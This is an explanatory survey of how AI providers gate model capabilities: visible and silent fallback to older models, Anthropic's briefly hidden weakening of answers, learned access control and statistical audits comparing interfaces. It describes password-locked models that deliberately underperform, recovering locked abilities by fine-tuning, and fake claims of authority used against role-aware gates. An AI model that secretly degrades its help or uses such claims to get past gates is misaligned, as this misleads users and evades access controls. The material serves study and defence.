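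Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also gives the 85% figure for version 5.1 and says that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. The two biology figures probably describe one improvement, since Anthropic kept Fable 5's biology safeguards for the new version. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that the interventions were part of the reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

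Fallback can also make the system slightly less safe in other ways. Anthropic ran about 720 simulated investigations of Fable 5.1 with its classifiers on. Cyber flags switched the conversation to Opus 4.8, and flags about biology or AI research switched it to the newer Opus 5. Scores on several measures of behaviour got slightly worse because the model that took over was sometimes less well aligned, meaning less likely to act as its developer intended. Anthropic points out that the weaker model is also less able to help someone with bad intentions. Anthropic ran the same test on Mythos 5.1 with every classifier except the cyber ones, and in that test a flag could block the conversation but not switch the model.

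### A safeguard that users could not see

The original Fable 5 had no fallback for requests about frontier model development, such as building infrastructure to train a large model or designing AI chips. It still answered these requests, but Anthropic weakened the answers without telling users.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the relevant passage on his blog the day after the launch. Anthropic named three methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the server adds to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, such as an adapter. Anthropic estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

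The company said it was concerned that Fable 5 would speed up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its contract terms were not enough to prevent this, because the developers it worried about most were the most willing to break the terms.

Researchers objected within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled at losing access to the leading models for his work, and at the underhand way it was done. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was obstructing elsewhere. His complaint would also apply to an open refusal, but much of the anger was about the secrecy, which Anthropic could fix without giving up the restriction.

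Almost at once, by 10 June, Anthropic decided to make the safeguard visible, with flagged requests falling back to Opus 4.8 as they did for cybersecurity and biology. Its explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduced the next day, was that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target, which had let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic now called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It also warned, in a statement to Goldman, that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

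According to Anthropic, early prototypes that weakened the model from the inside made its reasoning fail repeatedly and produced signs of apparent distress, but the launched version did not increase those signs.

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* treats the episode as a warning about AI systems in general. Under Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, Claude should be open about any way it is failing to help. The hidden safeguard did the opposite, even though Anthropic had not changed what it trained the model to do. A company could use the same technique to make answers less honest or less impartial for one political party or one person, and outsiders would find it very hard to notice. Forethought wants companies to promise not to make such undisclosed conditional changes, and to publish standards for the whole system as well as the model.

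Training also suppresses some answers without notice, but everybody uses the trained model and outsiders can study it for months. A conditional change is harder to study because it can affect only a handful of accounts for a few days.

### Two switches at OpenAI

In September 2025, people who had selected GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticed that the tone of some conversations changed abruptly and that another model was answering. OpenAI had announced earlier that month that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, but it didn't clearly tell users when a switch happened. After complaints, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on X that the company was testing a safety router for sensitive and emotional topics. The router chose a model for each message, the switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

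Telling users about a model switch only when they ask does little to help those who don't suspect one. Many of the users who did notice the switch were paying customers who specifically wanted GPT-4o, and they complained that harmless emotional messages triggered the router.

The other case involved GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026 and the first that OpenAI treated as having high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI used classifiers to detect signs of suspicious cyber activity and sent high-risk traffic to the older GPT-5.2. Developers found that GPT-5.2 was answering requests they had addressed to the newer model. OpenAI later added notices about the rerouting to an early test version of its command-line tool and promised them for its other interfaces within days. Developers could also check the API's request logs to see which model had responded.

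OpenAI acknowledged that the classifiers might flag legitimate security work, or even work unrelated to security. It asked users to report such errors and let affected users regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity. Because the checks applied to accounts, a developer who was wrongly flagged could lose the newer model for ordinary programming too.

Checks on whole accounts put frequent users at greater risk of a mistaken downgrade. Suppose each harmless request has a 0.1% chance of a false flag, these errors are independent, and one flag downgrades an account. After 1,000 requests each, about 63% of harmless accounts would have lost the better model. A sensible provider would require more than one flag, but the risk would still grow with use.

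### Whether to tell the user

How much users can find out depends on how the provider handles a flagged request. In a visible fallback, another model answers and the user gets a notice. In a silent fallback, the provider presents another model's answer as the chosen model's. An explicit error, such as OpenAI's `cyber_policy`, ends the request and returns a code that the developer's software can act on. Anthropic's hidden safeguard was harder to detect than any of these because the chosen model still answered, but less well. Users could not have discovered it even from an accurate model name in the logs.

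A notice helps users deal with mistakes. A biologist who sees that Opus 4.8 has answered can report a false flag, apply for access or take the question elsewhere. A researcher comparing models can discard the affected results. Without notices, even users whose requests were not altered have reason to doubt the answers. At Anthropic's estimated rate, the hidden safeguard would have affected about 300 requests in a million, but the people who sent the rest could not confirm that theirs were unaffected. Anyone who got a poor answer about training a model could reasonably wonder whether it was deliberate or an ordinary mistake.

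The main argument against telling users when a safeguard has acted is that it helps people probe the safeguard. Someone who sends many versions of a request can learn from the notices which versions trigger it. A visible classifier therefore needs a safety margin around whatever it protects, so it also catches some harmless requests. Secrecy can spare the users who send those requests an interruption, which is why Anthropic could present its hidden safeguard as the less intrusive choice.

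This argument is weak for silent fallback, because a determined prober can often detect a change of model by comparing answers, and an attacker can check whether an exploit works. Silent fallback mostly misleads users who were not looking for a switch. The argument is better for hidden weakening, which is harder to detect but also does the most damage to trust.

Providers can limit what a notice reveals by giving a category, such as "cyber", instead of a numerical score. Users then know what to appeal against, but not how close they came to passing. Providers can also look for probing in their records, and Anthropic gives attacks spread across many requests as one reason for keeping Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. Given these options, notifying users is the better default, although it causes some additional false flags for honest users.

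### Why most flags can be wrong

When malicious requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier flags can be harmless. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests (0.1%) are malicious, and a classifier detects 99% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 990 malicious requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct.

More generally, let p be the share of requests that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. The share of flags that are right is

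dp / (dp + f(1 - p)).

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% increases the result only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% increases it to about 50%.

The formula also applies to Anthropic's launch figure of "under 5% of sessions". If safeguards trigger in 5% of sessions, and we assume that 0.1% of sessions are malicious, only 2% of the flagged sessions would be malicious even if the classifiers caught every malicious one. Many of the remaining flags would concern dual-use work that Anthropic meant to divert. But the launch figure only measures how often users are interrupted, so it can't be used to judge how often the interruption is justified.

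How much these errors matter depends on what the provider does with a flag. If flagged requests fall back to a capable model, a harmless user gets a somewhat worse answer. Closing the account on the same evidence would be hard to defend, because in this example ten out of eleven flags are wrong.

### What a verified identity adds

An identity check provides evidence that the text of a request cannot. Suppose the provider asks for verification after each of the 10,980 flags and allows the request if the person passes. Assume that the people behind 90% of the harmless requests and 10% of the malicious ones pass.

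| Flagged requests | Harmless | Malicious | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender passes the check | 8,991 | 99 | 1% |
| Sender does not pass | 999 | 891 | 47% |

The provider now blocks 1,890 requests instead of 10,980, and nearly half of those it blocks are malicious, but it lets through 99 malicious requests that the classifier had caught. This trade is worthwhile only if the check separates the two groups and the provider can act against a verified user who turns out to be malicious, and neither condition holds when an attacker uses a stolen account.

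The case for reducing safeguards is stronger still for professional security testers, whose harmless requests closely resemble attacks. Suppose that one in 10,000 requests from verified testers is malicious, and that the classifier wrongly flags half of the harmless ones. In a million requests, it would stop 99 of the 100 malicious requests and interrupt 499,950 harmless ones. That is about 5,000 interruptions for each malicious request stopped, compared with ten for the general public. A provider can reasonably switch off such a classifier for testers who meet its eligibility rules, and rely instead on monitoring and the threat of withdrawing access.

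Serving different behaviour to different users requires the provider to know who each user is before the request arrives. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

A claim in the prompt is no substitute for verifying the user, because anyone can type "I am an authorised penetration tester". If attackers are as likely to type it as real testers are, the claim doesn't change the odds that a flagged request is malicious.

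## Role labels, passwords and keys built into the model

After verifying a user, a provider still needs a way to give that user different behaviour. It can choose another model or switch off a classifier, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Researchers have also tried to build the permission into the model, so that the same weights answer a manager's question but refuse the same question from a clerk.

The idea appeals most to organisations that have fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on their own records. A folder's access list limits who can open a document, but once a model has learned from that document, parts of its contents may be stored in weights that serve everybody, where the list no longer protects them. Segal, Shabtai and Elovici warn in *DOMBA* that training on restricted data can expose it to users who aren't allowed to see it.

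### Passwords in the prompt

The simplest gate of this kind is a secret phrase in the text that the model receives. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, describe several early versions, including the password-locked models that Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues built in 2024. Those models learn to imitate a weaker model whenever the password is missing. In outline, training minimises the negative log-probability of two kinds of target text:

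-log p(strong answer | password, request) - log p(weak answer | request).

A user without the password gets a worse answer instead of a refusal, much as some Fable 5 users would have under Anthropic's hidden safeguard. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered the locked abilities with a few demonstrations. Further training can generally restore abilities that earlier training locked.

SudoLM, which Qin Liu and colleagues also introduced in 2024, locks chosen areas of knowledge and is meant to leave the rest unaffected. It uses direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For a restricted question, the preferred answer is the informative one if the key is present and a refusal if it isn't. Training minimises -log σ(βg), where g is the increase in the log-probability of the preferred answer since training began, minus the increase for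 the rejected one. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much weight g has.

A phrase shared by a whole tier is a poor credential. One copied conversation reveals it to outsiders, and if the model learned the phrase in training, the provider has to retrain the model to change it. In *sudoLLM* (a separate project despite the name), Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues have the system supply the credential instead of the user. The system adds a subtle bias to each query according to who sent it, and they train the model to release sensitive information only for authorised users. The signal still reaches the model as part of its input, so the user's own text can weaken its effect.

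### Role labels

A server that has identified the user can also state their role openly in the prompt. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model learns to act on these role labels.

They first define A(r) as the set of requests that role r may make, including everything allowed to the roles below it. The model should answer a request x as usual if x is in A(r), and refuse with probability 1 if it isn't. Ordinary access control software can apply this rule exactly once it knows A(r), but a trained model only approximates it from examples.

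The examples came from two invented companies with 20 roles each. In the first, a chief executive directly supervises the other 19 roles. The second has four departments with their own managers. For one dataset, Almheiri and colleagues grouped the instructions in Dolly, a public collection of about 15,000 requests and answers, by similarity and assigned the groups to roles. For the other, they had GPT-4.1 mini invent requests to suit each job. They then turned each instruction into four training examples. Two gave the answer, one to the lowest role entitled to it and one to that role's immediate superior. The other two gave a refusal, one to a subordinate or unrelated role and one to a role from outside the company. Each version of the data had 6,000 examples.

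The team compared small BERT-family classifiers, which read a request and a role and predict "allow" or "deny", with large language models fine-tuned to make the same prediction. They also tried role-conditioned generation, in which the large model writes either the answer or a refusal. The table gives false grants as a share of forbidden requests and false denials as a share of permitted ones.

| Method | Data | Accuracy | False grants | False denials |
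|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT Large, classifier | Dolly | 90.0% | 18.9% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, classifier | Dolly | 81.8% | 29.0% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, generation | Dolly | 78.0% | 25.8% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, classifier | Invented requests | 89.3% | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, generation | Invented requests | 85.3% | 31.2% | 5.3% |

The problem with these systems is false grants. Even the best of them answered nearly one in five forbidden requests, and accuracy hides this because it depends on the mix of requests. If 95% of a real company's requests were permitted, the Llama classifier in the fourth row would be right about 97% of the time while still letting through a quarter of the forbidden requests. (The published rates are consistent with each other only if about 60% of the test requests were permitted, although the paper describes an even split.) On the invented requests,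 that classifier's false-grant rate also had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points across companies and training runs, so a company could hardly know in advance what rate it would get.

Nearly every system rejected almost all requests from roles that did not exist in the company. The systems did much worse when real employees asked for somebody else's material, which is the case a company would care about most. The Llama generator refused only 74% of those requests on the Dolly data.

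Almheiri and colleagues also began forbidden requests with a false claim of authority, such as being the chief executive. A smaller Llama classifier resisted 70% of these attempts, or 87% after training on similar ones. Users could not edit the role label the server inserted, but they could write something that looked like it. Both reach the model as text, and nothing in the model's design guarantees that it will follow the server's label over the user's imitation.

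### Policies in the prompt

A label such as "office clerk" works only if the model has learned what clerks may see. The server can instead put the access policy in the prompt, next to the user's identity. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions that a model has to turn into SQL, a language for querying databases.

The study used two public benchmarks, Spider and BIRD, and gave every database four roles. The most senior role could read everything, the second only some tables, the third only some columns of each table, and the most junior only a little non-sensitive data. A program compared the tables and columns each question needed with the role's permissions and marked the question "permit" or "deny". The model had to write a working query for the permitted questions and refuse the others.

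Klisura and colleagues fine-tuned two models on roughly equal numbers of permitted and denied examples from Spider. They trained the models to reply with either the query or a fixed refusal, applying the usual next-token loss only to the reply. The main score was F1 for refusals, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of refusals that were justified) and recall (the share of forbidden requests that the model refused). A fine-tuned Mistral 7B scored 0.933 on new Spider questions but only 0.663 on BIRD, which has larger databases and longer policies.

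A design in which one model wrote the query and another checked it against the policy performed better on BIRD. With GPT-4o-mini writing the queries, it scored 0.877 on Spider and 0.852 on BIRD. Fine-tuning seems to have taught Mistral the permissions of databases like those in Spider more than how to read policies in general.

Klisura and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model wrongly permitted more requests as policies got longer: 8% under short BIRD policies, 20% under medium ones and 40% under long ones, which averaged about 22,700 characters. I would not rely on the exact rates.

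The same results give the two-model design a false-permit rate of 33% under long policies and a refusal recall of 97%. These figures conflict, because a system that refuses 97% of forbidden requests can wrongly permit only 3% of them. The F1 scores do fall as policies get longer in all three designs that the team compared.

Smaller models sometimes began a reply with "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query anyway. An access check that ran before the model would have stopped at the refusal, but a language model keeps generating tokens until something ends the reply.

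Asking the model to reason before it decides helps somewhat. When Klisura and colleagues removed the reasoning step from their two-model design, its score on Spider fell from 0.877 to 0.798. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) uses such reasoning for learned access control. It attaches access requirements to the user's prompt, the supplied documents and the available tools, and has the model decide on authorisation as part of its reasoning.

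### What a 25% error rate means for a persistent user

Several of the false-grant rates for role-aware models are close to 25%. If each attempt at a forbidden request has an independent 25% chance of being granted, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%.

Real attempts are not independent, because they all go to the same weights. If the server always picks the most probable token, a user who sends the same text ten times will normally get the same refusal each time. A 25% success rate may also be an average over very different requests. If a quarter of forbidden requests always got through and the rest never did, ten attempts at a request would succeed no more often than one. Let q be the chance of success for a particular request. If repeated attempts at that request are independent, the average chance of at least one success in n attempts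 is 1 - E[(1 - q)^n], where E is the average over requests. This is never more than 1 - (1 - E[q])^n, so variation between requests can only reduce the chance of at least one success in ten attempts below 94%.

A determined user, though, will change the wording after each refusal, which may raise the success rate on later attempts above 25%, and a colleague can reuse whatever wording worked. On the other hand, the company can notice a run of refusals and suspend the account. The 94% is best treated as a reason not to judge a gate by how it handles single requests.

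### Adapters loaded for each user

The server can control access itself, instead of relying on the model, by keeping restricted knowledge in separate adapters and loading only those the user is allowed to use. The most common kind of adapter, called LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the shorter side of each thin matrix is 16, the adapter contains 131,072 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W.

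According to El Feghali and colleagues, AdapterSwap (William Fleshman and colleagues, 2024) trains an adapter for each domain of knowledge and restricts which adapters the system may retrieve for a given user. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also lists AC-LoRA, a 2025 system for models that handle more than text, among the methods with an adapter for each domain.

*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) formally defines this approach. A security domain is a collection of records that require the same credentials. A surrounding system authenticates the user, looks up the set of domains they may access, and attaches that set to every query. The user cannot see or change the set. The mechanism is correct if every answer comes only from parameters that belong to those domains or to no domain.

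"Permissioned LLMs" proposes three ways to arrange the adapters. "Activate" keeps one adapter for each domain and switches on those for the domains a user may access. "Merge" combines existing adapters for users with access to several domains. "Union" trains a new adapter on the pooled data of each combination of domains. Pooling lets the model learn from the domains together, but ten domains have 1,023 possible combinations, so a company would have to train adapters only for the combinations its staff use.

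This design comes much closer to noninterference than a role label does. If the server answers a clerk using only the base model and the clerk's own adapter, the salary adapter can't affect the text of the answer, whatever the clerk asks. This holds only if no salary data went into the shared weights or the clerk's adapter, and if the server chooses the adapters correctly. Jayaraman and colleagues demand this kind of separation because they consider probabilistic protection unsatisfactory for access control.

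They also wanted a measure that an auditor could use to find faults in an implementation. Take questions about a set of domains U, and let V be another set with no domain in common. The access advantage compares how relevant the answers are when the model uses the parameters for U and when it uses those for V:

E[relevance with U - relevance with V] ≥ α.

Here E is the average over the questions and over the choices of V, relevance runs from 0 to 1, and α is the advantage the system achieves. The paper also allows comparisons other than subtraction. One version of the measure uses ordinary task performance, and another uses membership inference, an attempt to tell whether a given record was in the training data. Jayaraman and colleagues tried the mechanisms on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and they report in the conference version of their paper that the mechanisms were effective on five public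 datasets.

A high access advantage shows that the right adapter helps, but the wrong one may still leak information. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions about the finance department correctly with the finance adapter and 35% with another, an advantage of 0.45. If the base model, before any training on company data, also gets 35%, the wrong adapter probably reveals nothing new. If the base model gets 20%, a leak is one possible explanation for the other 15 points. A single memorised password would also barely change the average score, so an auditor would want both the base model's score and a search for specific secrets.

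### Keys that scramble the computation

An adapter file must be stored where the server can load it, and anyone who steals a copy can load it too. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) combines an adapter with a lock on the model's final computation.

Khan trains the model on two copies of every example. One begins with a key for a role (general, code or mathematics) and ends with the proper answer, while the other has no key and ends with a marker that means "blocked". Khan also adds code just before the model's last layer, which turns the internal activations into token probabilities. Without a key, this code scrambles the activations by reordering them, flipping some signs and applying reflections. These operations preserve lengths and angles, so they can be undone exactly, and the server applies the inverse when it receives the right key. The scrambling changes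 with every request.

Llama 3.2 3B gave useful answers to 93% to 96% of prompts with the right key, and to 3% to 8% with a wrong key. The tests were small, with 20 examples for each main benchmark. In one test, all six prompts gave the same output when the scrambling changed, but with so few prompts the true failure rate could still be up to about 39%. The lock also made the model about 40% slower.

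In production, if the key is missing, K-OTG's server returns the block marker without generating anything from the scrambled model. The protection then comes from an ordinary check in the server's code, and Khan assumes that nobody can bypass that code or steal the server's secret. Someone with control of the machine could remove the check. The scrambling may still be useful if a programmer forgets the check on one route, because the model's output there should be nonsense.

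### Steering how the model uses a document

Sun and colleagues' system, Permit, deals with information already in the model's context. A clerk may be allowed to read only part of a patient's record. A filter that admits or withholds whole documents can't separate out that part, so the model may receive the complete record and have to leave out what the clerk isn't allowed to see.

Sun and colleagues ran the same question and document through a model with and without a system prompt stating the user's permissions, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The differences lay mostly along a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 of 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation. Permit learns a small set of such directions and corrects the activations only along them. If h is the list of activations at one layer and R projects it onto those directions, the better of its two versions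 replaces h with

h + aR^T(Wz + b - z), where z = Rh.

The server selects W and b according to the user's permission, and the parameter a sets the strength of the correction. Training leaves the original model unchanged and adjusts only these few added numbers to make permitted answers more likely.

The test data covered about 16,000 documents from a medical management system, with four roles and four permission levels for each role. Without any permission rule, 97% of answers contained something restricted. Writing the rules in the system prompt reduced this to 9.0% for Llama 3.1 8B but only to 42.2% for Qwen. Permit reduced it to 0.0% for Llama and 2.5% for Qwen. On Llama, the permitted part of the answers had almost the same F1 with Permit (0.828) as with the written rules (0.832).

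When users pretended to be administrators, Llama leaked in 14.0% of cases with the written rules and 1.0% with Permit. The server chooses the correction, so a user can't replace it by typing another role. The restricted text still influences the activations. Sun and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the defence, and they present Permit as a way to strengthen existing access control, not replace it.

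*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also steers activations, without training the model. It argues against methods that divide up the parameters, because restricted knowledge and general ability are so entangled that separating them cleanly without damaging the model is nearly impossible. This objection is persuasive for a model already trained on everything, but weaker for one whose developer plans the separation from the beginning.

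### A key that rearranges released weights

El Feghali and colleagues designed Tiered Language Models so that anyone can download a model's weights, but only people with a key can use some of its abilities. No server controls access to the model, so the protection has to work even when an attacker has the weights.

The key is a list of swaps covering about 5% of the model's parameters. Each swap exchanges two attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, or two individual neurons, always between different layers. The swaps change what the model computes by moving the weights without changing their values. The public uses the weights as published, and an authorised user applies the swaps first.

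Swapping parts of an ordinary model damages it. When El Feghali and colleagues applied random swaps to 5% of the parameters of Qwen-3-8B, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. The developer therefore has to train both arrangements from scratch. During pretraining, both learn from the same public text. Errors by the keyed arrangement change all the parameters, while errors by the public arrangement change only the 95% that aren't swappable, so the public arrangement learns to rely on those.

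The private training comes next. The developer freezes the 95% and trains only the swappable parameters, in their keyed arrangement, on the private data. These parameters are still present in the public model, and changing them could disturb it. The training therefore minimises

private loss + β × (drift of the public model).

The private loss measures the keyed model's errors on the private data. The drift measures how much private training changes the public model's predictions, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after. A larger β protects the public behaviour better but makes the private data harder to learn.

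El Feghali and colleagues built models with 180 million and 650 million parameters, which are very small by current standards. The larger model learned Spanish with the key but did not improve at it without the key. In another experiment, the smaller model memorised facts about 400 invented people, and recalled all of the facts with the key and none without it.

They then gave an attacker the weights and half of the biographies, but no key. The attacker fine-tuned the public arrangement on that half to see whether the model would recall the other half. The model learned the biographies it was shown but got none of the others right, even after 100 passes through the data. Models that had never seen any of the biographies did just as well, so the hidden memories did not help the attacker.

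This is a good test of whether fine-tuning recovers hidden facts, because one invented person's salary can't be inferred from another's. It is much less informative about abilities. A model trained on half of a Spanish corpus learns a great deal that applies to the other half, and dangerous skills are probably more like a language than a list of salaries. The team did not run its attacks on the Spanish model or on the one that had learned to follow instructions.

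For another attacker, who knew part of the key, accuracy stayed near zero until they had more than 90% of the swaps, and then rose steeply. Guessing the whole key at random is hopeless, since the larger model's key takes up at least 12.7 kibibytes (about 104,000 bits). A cleverer search might exploit the structure of the model. El Feghali and colleagues found that the sizes of the weights partly reveal which components the key moves, but not where they go. The keyed arrangement is also good at ordinary English, which might let an attacker score guesses without any private data. The researchers did not test such searches, and they offer no cryptographic proof of security.

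Training the keyed arrangement at only every twentieth step adds about 5% to the computation needed for pretraining, and the model still learns the private behaviour almost as well. The same design supports several tiers. A small model learned German, Turkish and Spanish behind three keys, with each higher tier including the lower ones.

A leaked key may be the harder problem. A provider can cancel a stolen API key within minutes, but a leaked list of swaps keeps working on files people have already downloaded. One careless or dishonest customer could open the tier to everyone for as long as copies of the weights exist. Publishing a new model with a new key would protect only what the old model did not contain.

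### Is a learned gate access control?

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of default denial, a model that has learned to refuse does not count as access control. A role-aware model refuses because refusals followed similar text in training, and nobody can list in advance the requests it will fail to refuse. For their experiment, Klisura and colleagues needed correct labels for tens of thousands of questions, and got them from a deterministic program that checked tables and columns against the user's permissions. A company could put that kind of program in front of its database and would have no reason to train a model to imitate it.

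Loading a different adapter for each user is access control, provided that the server chooses the adapter and the training data was kept separate. Tiered Language Models, in which a key selects the computation, are closer to encryption with a cipher whose security is unproven. In Permit, the server enforces which correction the model gets, but the correction's effect on the answer is still statistical.

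Defenders of learned gates can reply that they would keep the other checks. A gate that catches three quarters of forbidden requests would cut the leaks left by a server check by a factor of four, if its failures were independent of the server's. Defenders can also argue that a database filter can't withhold what a model has already learned from a restricted document. Even when the restricted material is still in a document that a filter could block, a user may be entitled to a conclusion drawn from it but not to the details, so a person or a system has to judge the wording of the answer.

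The reply is sound but limited. It implies that the learned gate is most valuable where the knowledge can't be kept separate. A company can usually separate its salary records, either by leaving them out of the shared training data or by putting them in an adapter that only payroll staff can load. Offensive security skill is harder to separate because it draws on the same understanding of software that ordinary programmers need. A provider that wants one model to have that understanding and withhold some of its uses has little choice but to rely partly on learned behaviour.

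The extra layer can also do harm if people trust it too much. A manager who believes the assistant will enforce each employee's access rights is more likely to let someone train it on the salary file. Unauthorised employees who cannot open the salary folder could then ask the model, which would answer about one in four of them at the false-grant rates that Almheiri and colleagues measured.

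## Finding hidden differences by comparing answers

Outsiders can look for hidden differences by differential testing, which means sending the same inputs through two accounts or interfaces and comparing the replies. They usually see only the answers, whereas the provider has records of which model, instructions and classifiers produced them.

One pair of answers proves little because the model's output is partly random. A free account that gets a refusal might have got help on the next attempt. A careful tester therefore sends many matched prompts, each in a fresh conversation with the same settings, and alternates between the accounts so that an update to the model affects both. Repeating each prompt on the same account shows how much the answers vary by chance.

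P(y | x) is the probability that the first account receives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) is the same probability for the second account. The null hypothesis is that P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt in the test. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap between the accounts' answers at least as large as the observed one if this hypothesis is true, and testers usually reject the hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%. Comparing an account with itself is also a useful check, because a sound procedure should then reject the hypothesis only about 5% of the time.

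### The web against the API

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, compared the public websites of two AI products with their APIs. They wrote 100 sensitive statements, 20 each on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other offensive topics such as violence and drugs. The political ones included "What happened in Tiananmen Square?" and one about how to join the Black Lives Matter movement. During one week in October 2025, they sent each statement to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once through each model's website and once through its API, which produced 400 answers. Scripts sent the API requests, but a researcher entered the website prompts by hand because the websites blocked automation.

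Two of the researchers together judged which answer in each pair was more moderated, meaning more restricted, censored or cautious. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same comparison. The table shows how many of the 100 pairs each judge found unequally moderated, and which answer was more moderated.

| Judge | Gemini: web more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: web more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
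|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

The GPT-4o figures in the paper's abstract are shares of answer pairs, although the abstract presents them as moderation rates. For Gemini they are 18% on the web and 9% through the API, and for ChatGPT 18% and 13%. They leave out the pairs in which GPT-4o found both answers equally moderated. Including those pairs gives moderation rates of 84% on the web and 75% through the API for Gemini, and 74% on the web and 69% through the API for ChatGPT.

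GPT-4o's verdicts are also compatible with no difference between the interfaces. If neither were stricter, each unequal pair would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as lopsided as 18 to 9 would happen about 12% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 18 to 13 about 47%. Chance cannot plausibly explain Claude's splits of 42 to 6 and 78 to 5. The evidence that the websites are stricter therefore comes mostly from Claude's verdicts, and the judges hardly agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.28 between GPT-4o and Claude on moderation for Gemini and 0.17 for ChatGPT. Claude and the researchers gave the same verdict on only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs.

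Lipphardt and colleagues also ran a classifier that labelled each answer separately. It labelled 82% of web answers and 58% of API answers as moderated, but that gap comes entirely from ChatGPT (86% of web answers and 26% of API answers). For Gemini, it labelled more API answers than web answers as moderated (89% and 78%).

Answer length is the clearest evidence that the interfaces behaved differently, and measuring it doesn't require a judge. ChatGPT's answers averaged 2,752 characters on the web and 1,389 through the API, while Gemini's averaged 1,746 on the web and 2,333 through the API. Both gaps are far too large to be due to chance. It is much less certain that the websites were more restrictive, because the judges were told to count warnings and disclaimers as moderation, and longer answers have more room for them.

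The API and website tests also differed in more than the interface. Through the API, the researchers supplied their own system prompt, one sentence telling the model to respond as an expert. On the websites, they had to put that sentence in the user's message, which came after any hidden system prompt from the provider. OpenAI had also begun testing its router for sensitive conversations in ChatGPT the month before. Lipphardt and colleagues acknowledge that they used no harmless prompts for comparison, so a website that adds caveats to everything would look the same as one that is stricter about sensitive topics.

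### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose an auditor simply counts refusals, and the true rates are p = 9% through the API and q = 18% on the web. Let m be the average of the two rates, 13.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the auditor needs about

n = [1.96 √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² / (q − p)²

independent prompts per interface. The result is about 225, or 450 in total. With only 100 per interface, the auditor would miss the difference more than half the time. If the rates were 9% and 13.5%, half the gap, the auditor would need about 770 per interface.

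Sending the same prompts to both interfaces can reduce these numbers. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results, ignores prompts that both interfaces refuse or both answer, because they don't show which interface is stricter. If b prompts get a refusal only on the web and c only through the API, the statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level.

The saving depends on how much the refusals overlap. If the website refuses everything the API refuses plus another 9% of prompts, about 85 pairs are enough. If refusals on the two interfaces are unrelated, the auditor needs about 228 pairs and there is no saving. Real interfaces probably fall in between, since they are likely to refuse some of the same requests.

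Asking 23 prompts ten times each is not a substitute for asking 225 different prompts, because the repeats measure only those 23 more precisely and the interfaces may treat other prompts differently. Auditors also have to allow for the number of comparisons they make. Someone who runs 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing differs.

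### Comparing the whole text

Counting refusals would not reveal a safeguard that weakens answers, such as the one Anthropic originally hid in Fable 5. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a test that compares complete answers, to check whether companies selling access to Meta's openly published Llama models were running them unmodified.

Their test measures how much two answers overlap. Let k(y, y') be the number of positions at which answers y and y' have the same character. For one prompt, let y and y' be answers from the reference model, and z and z' answers from the API under test. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

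MMD = E[k(y, y')] + E[k(z, z')] − 2E[k(y, z)],
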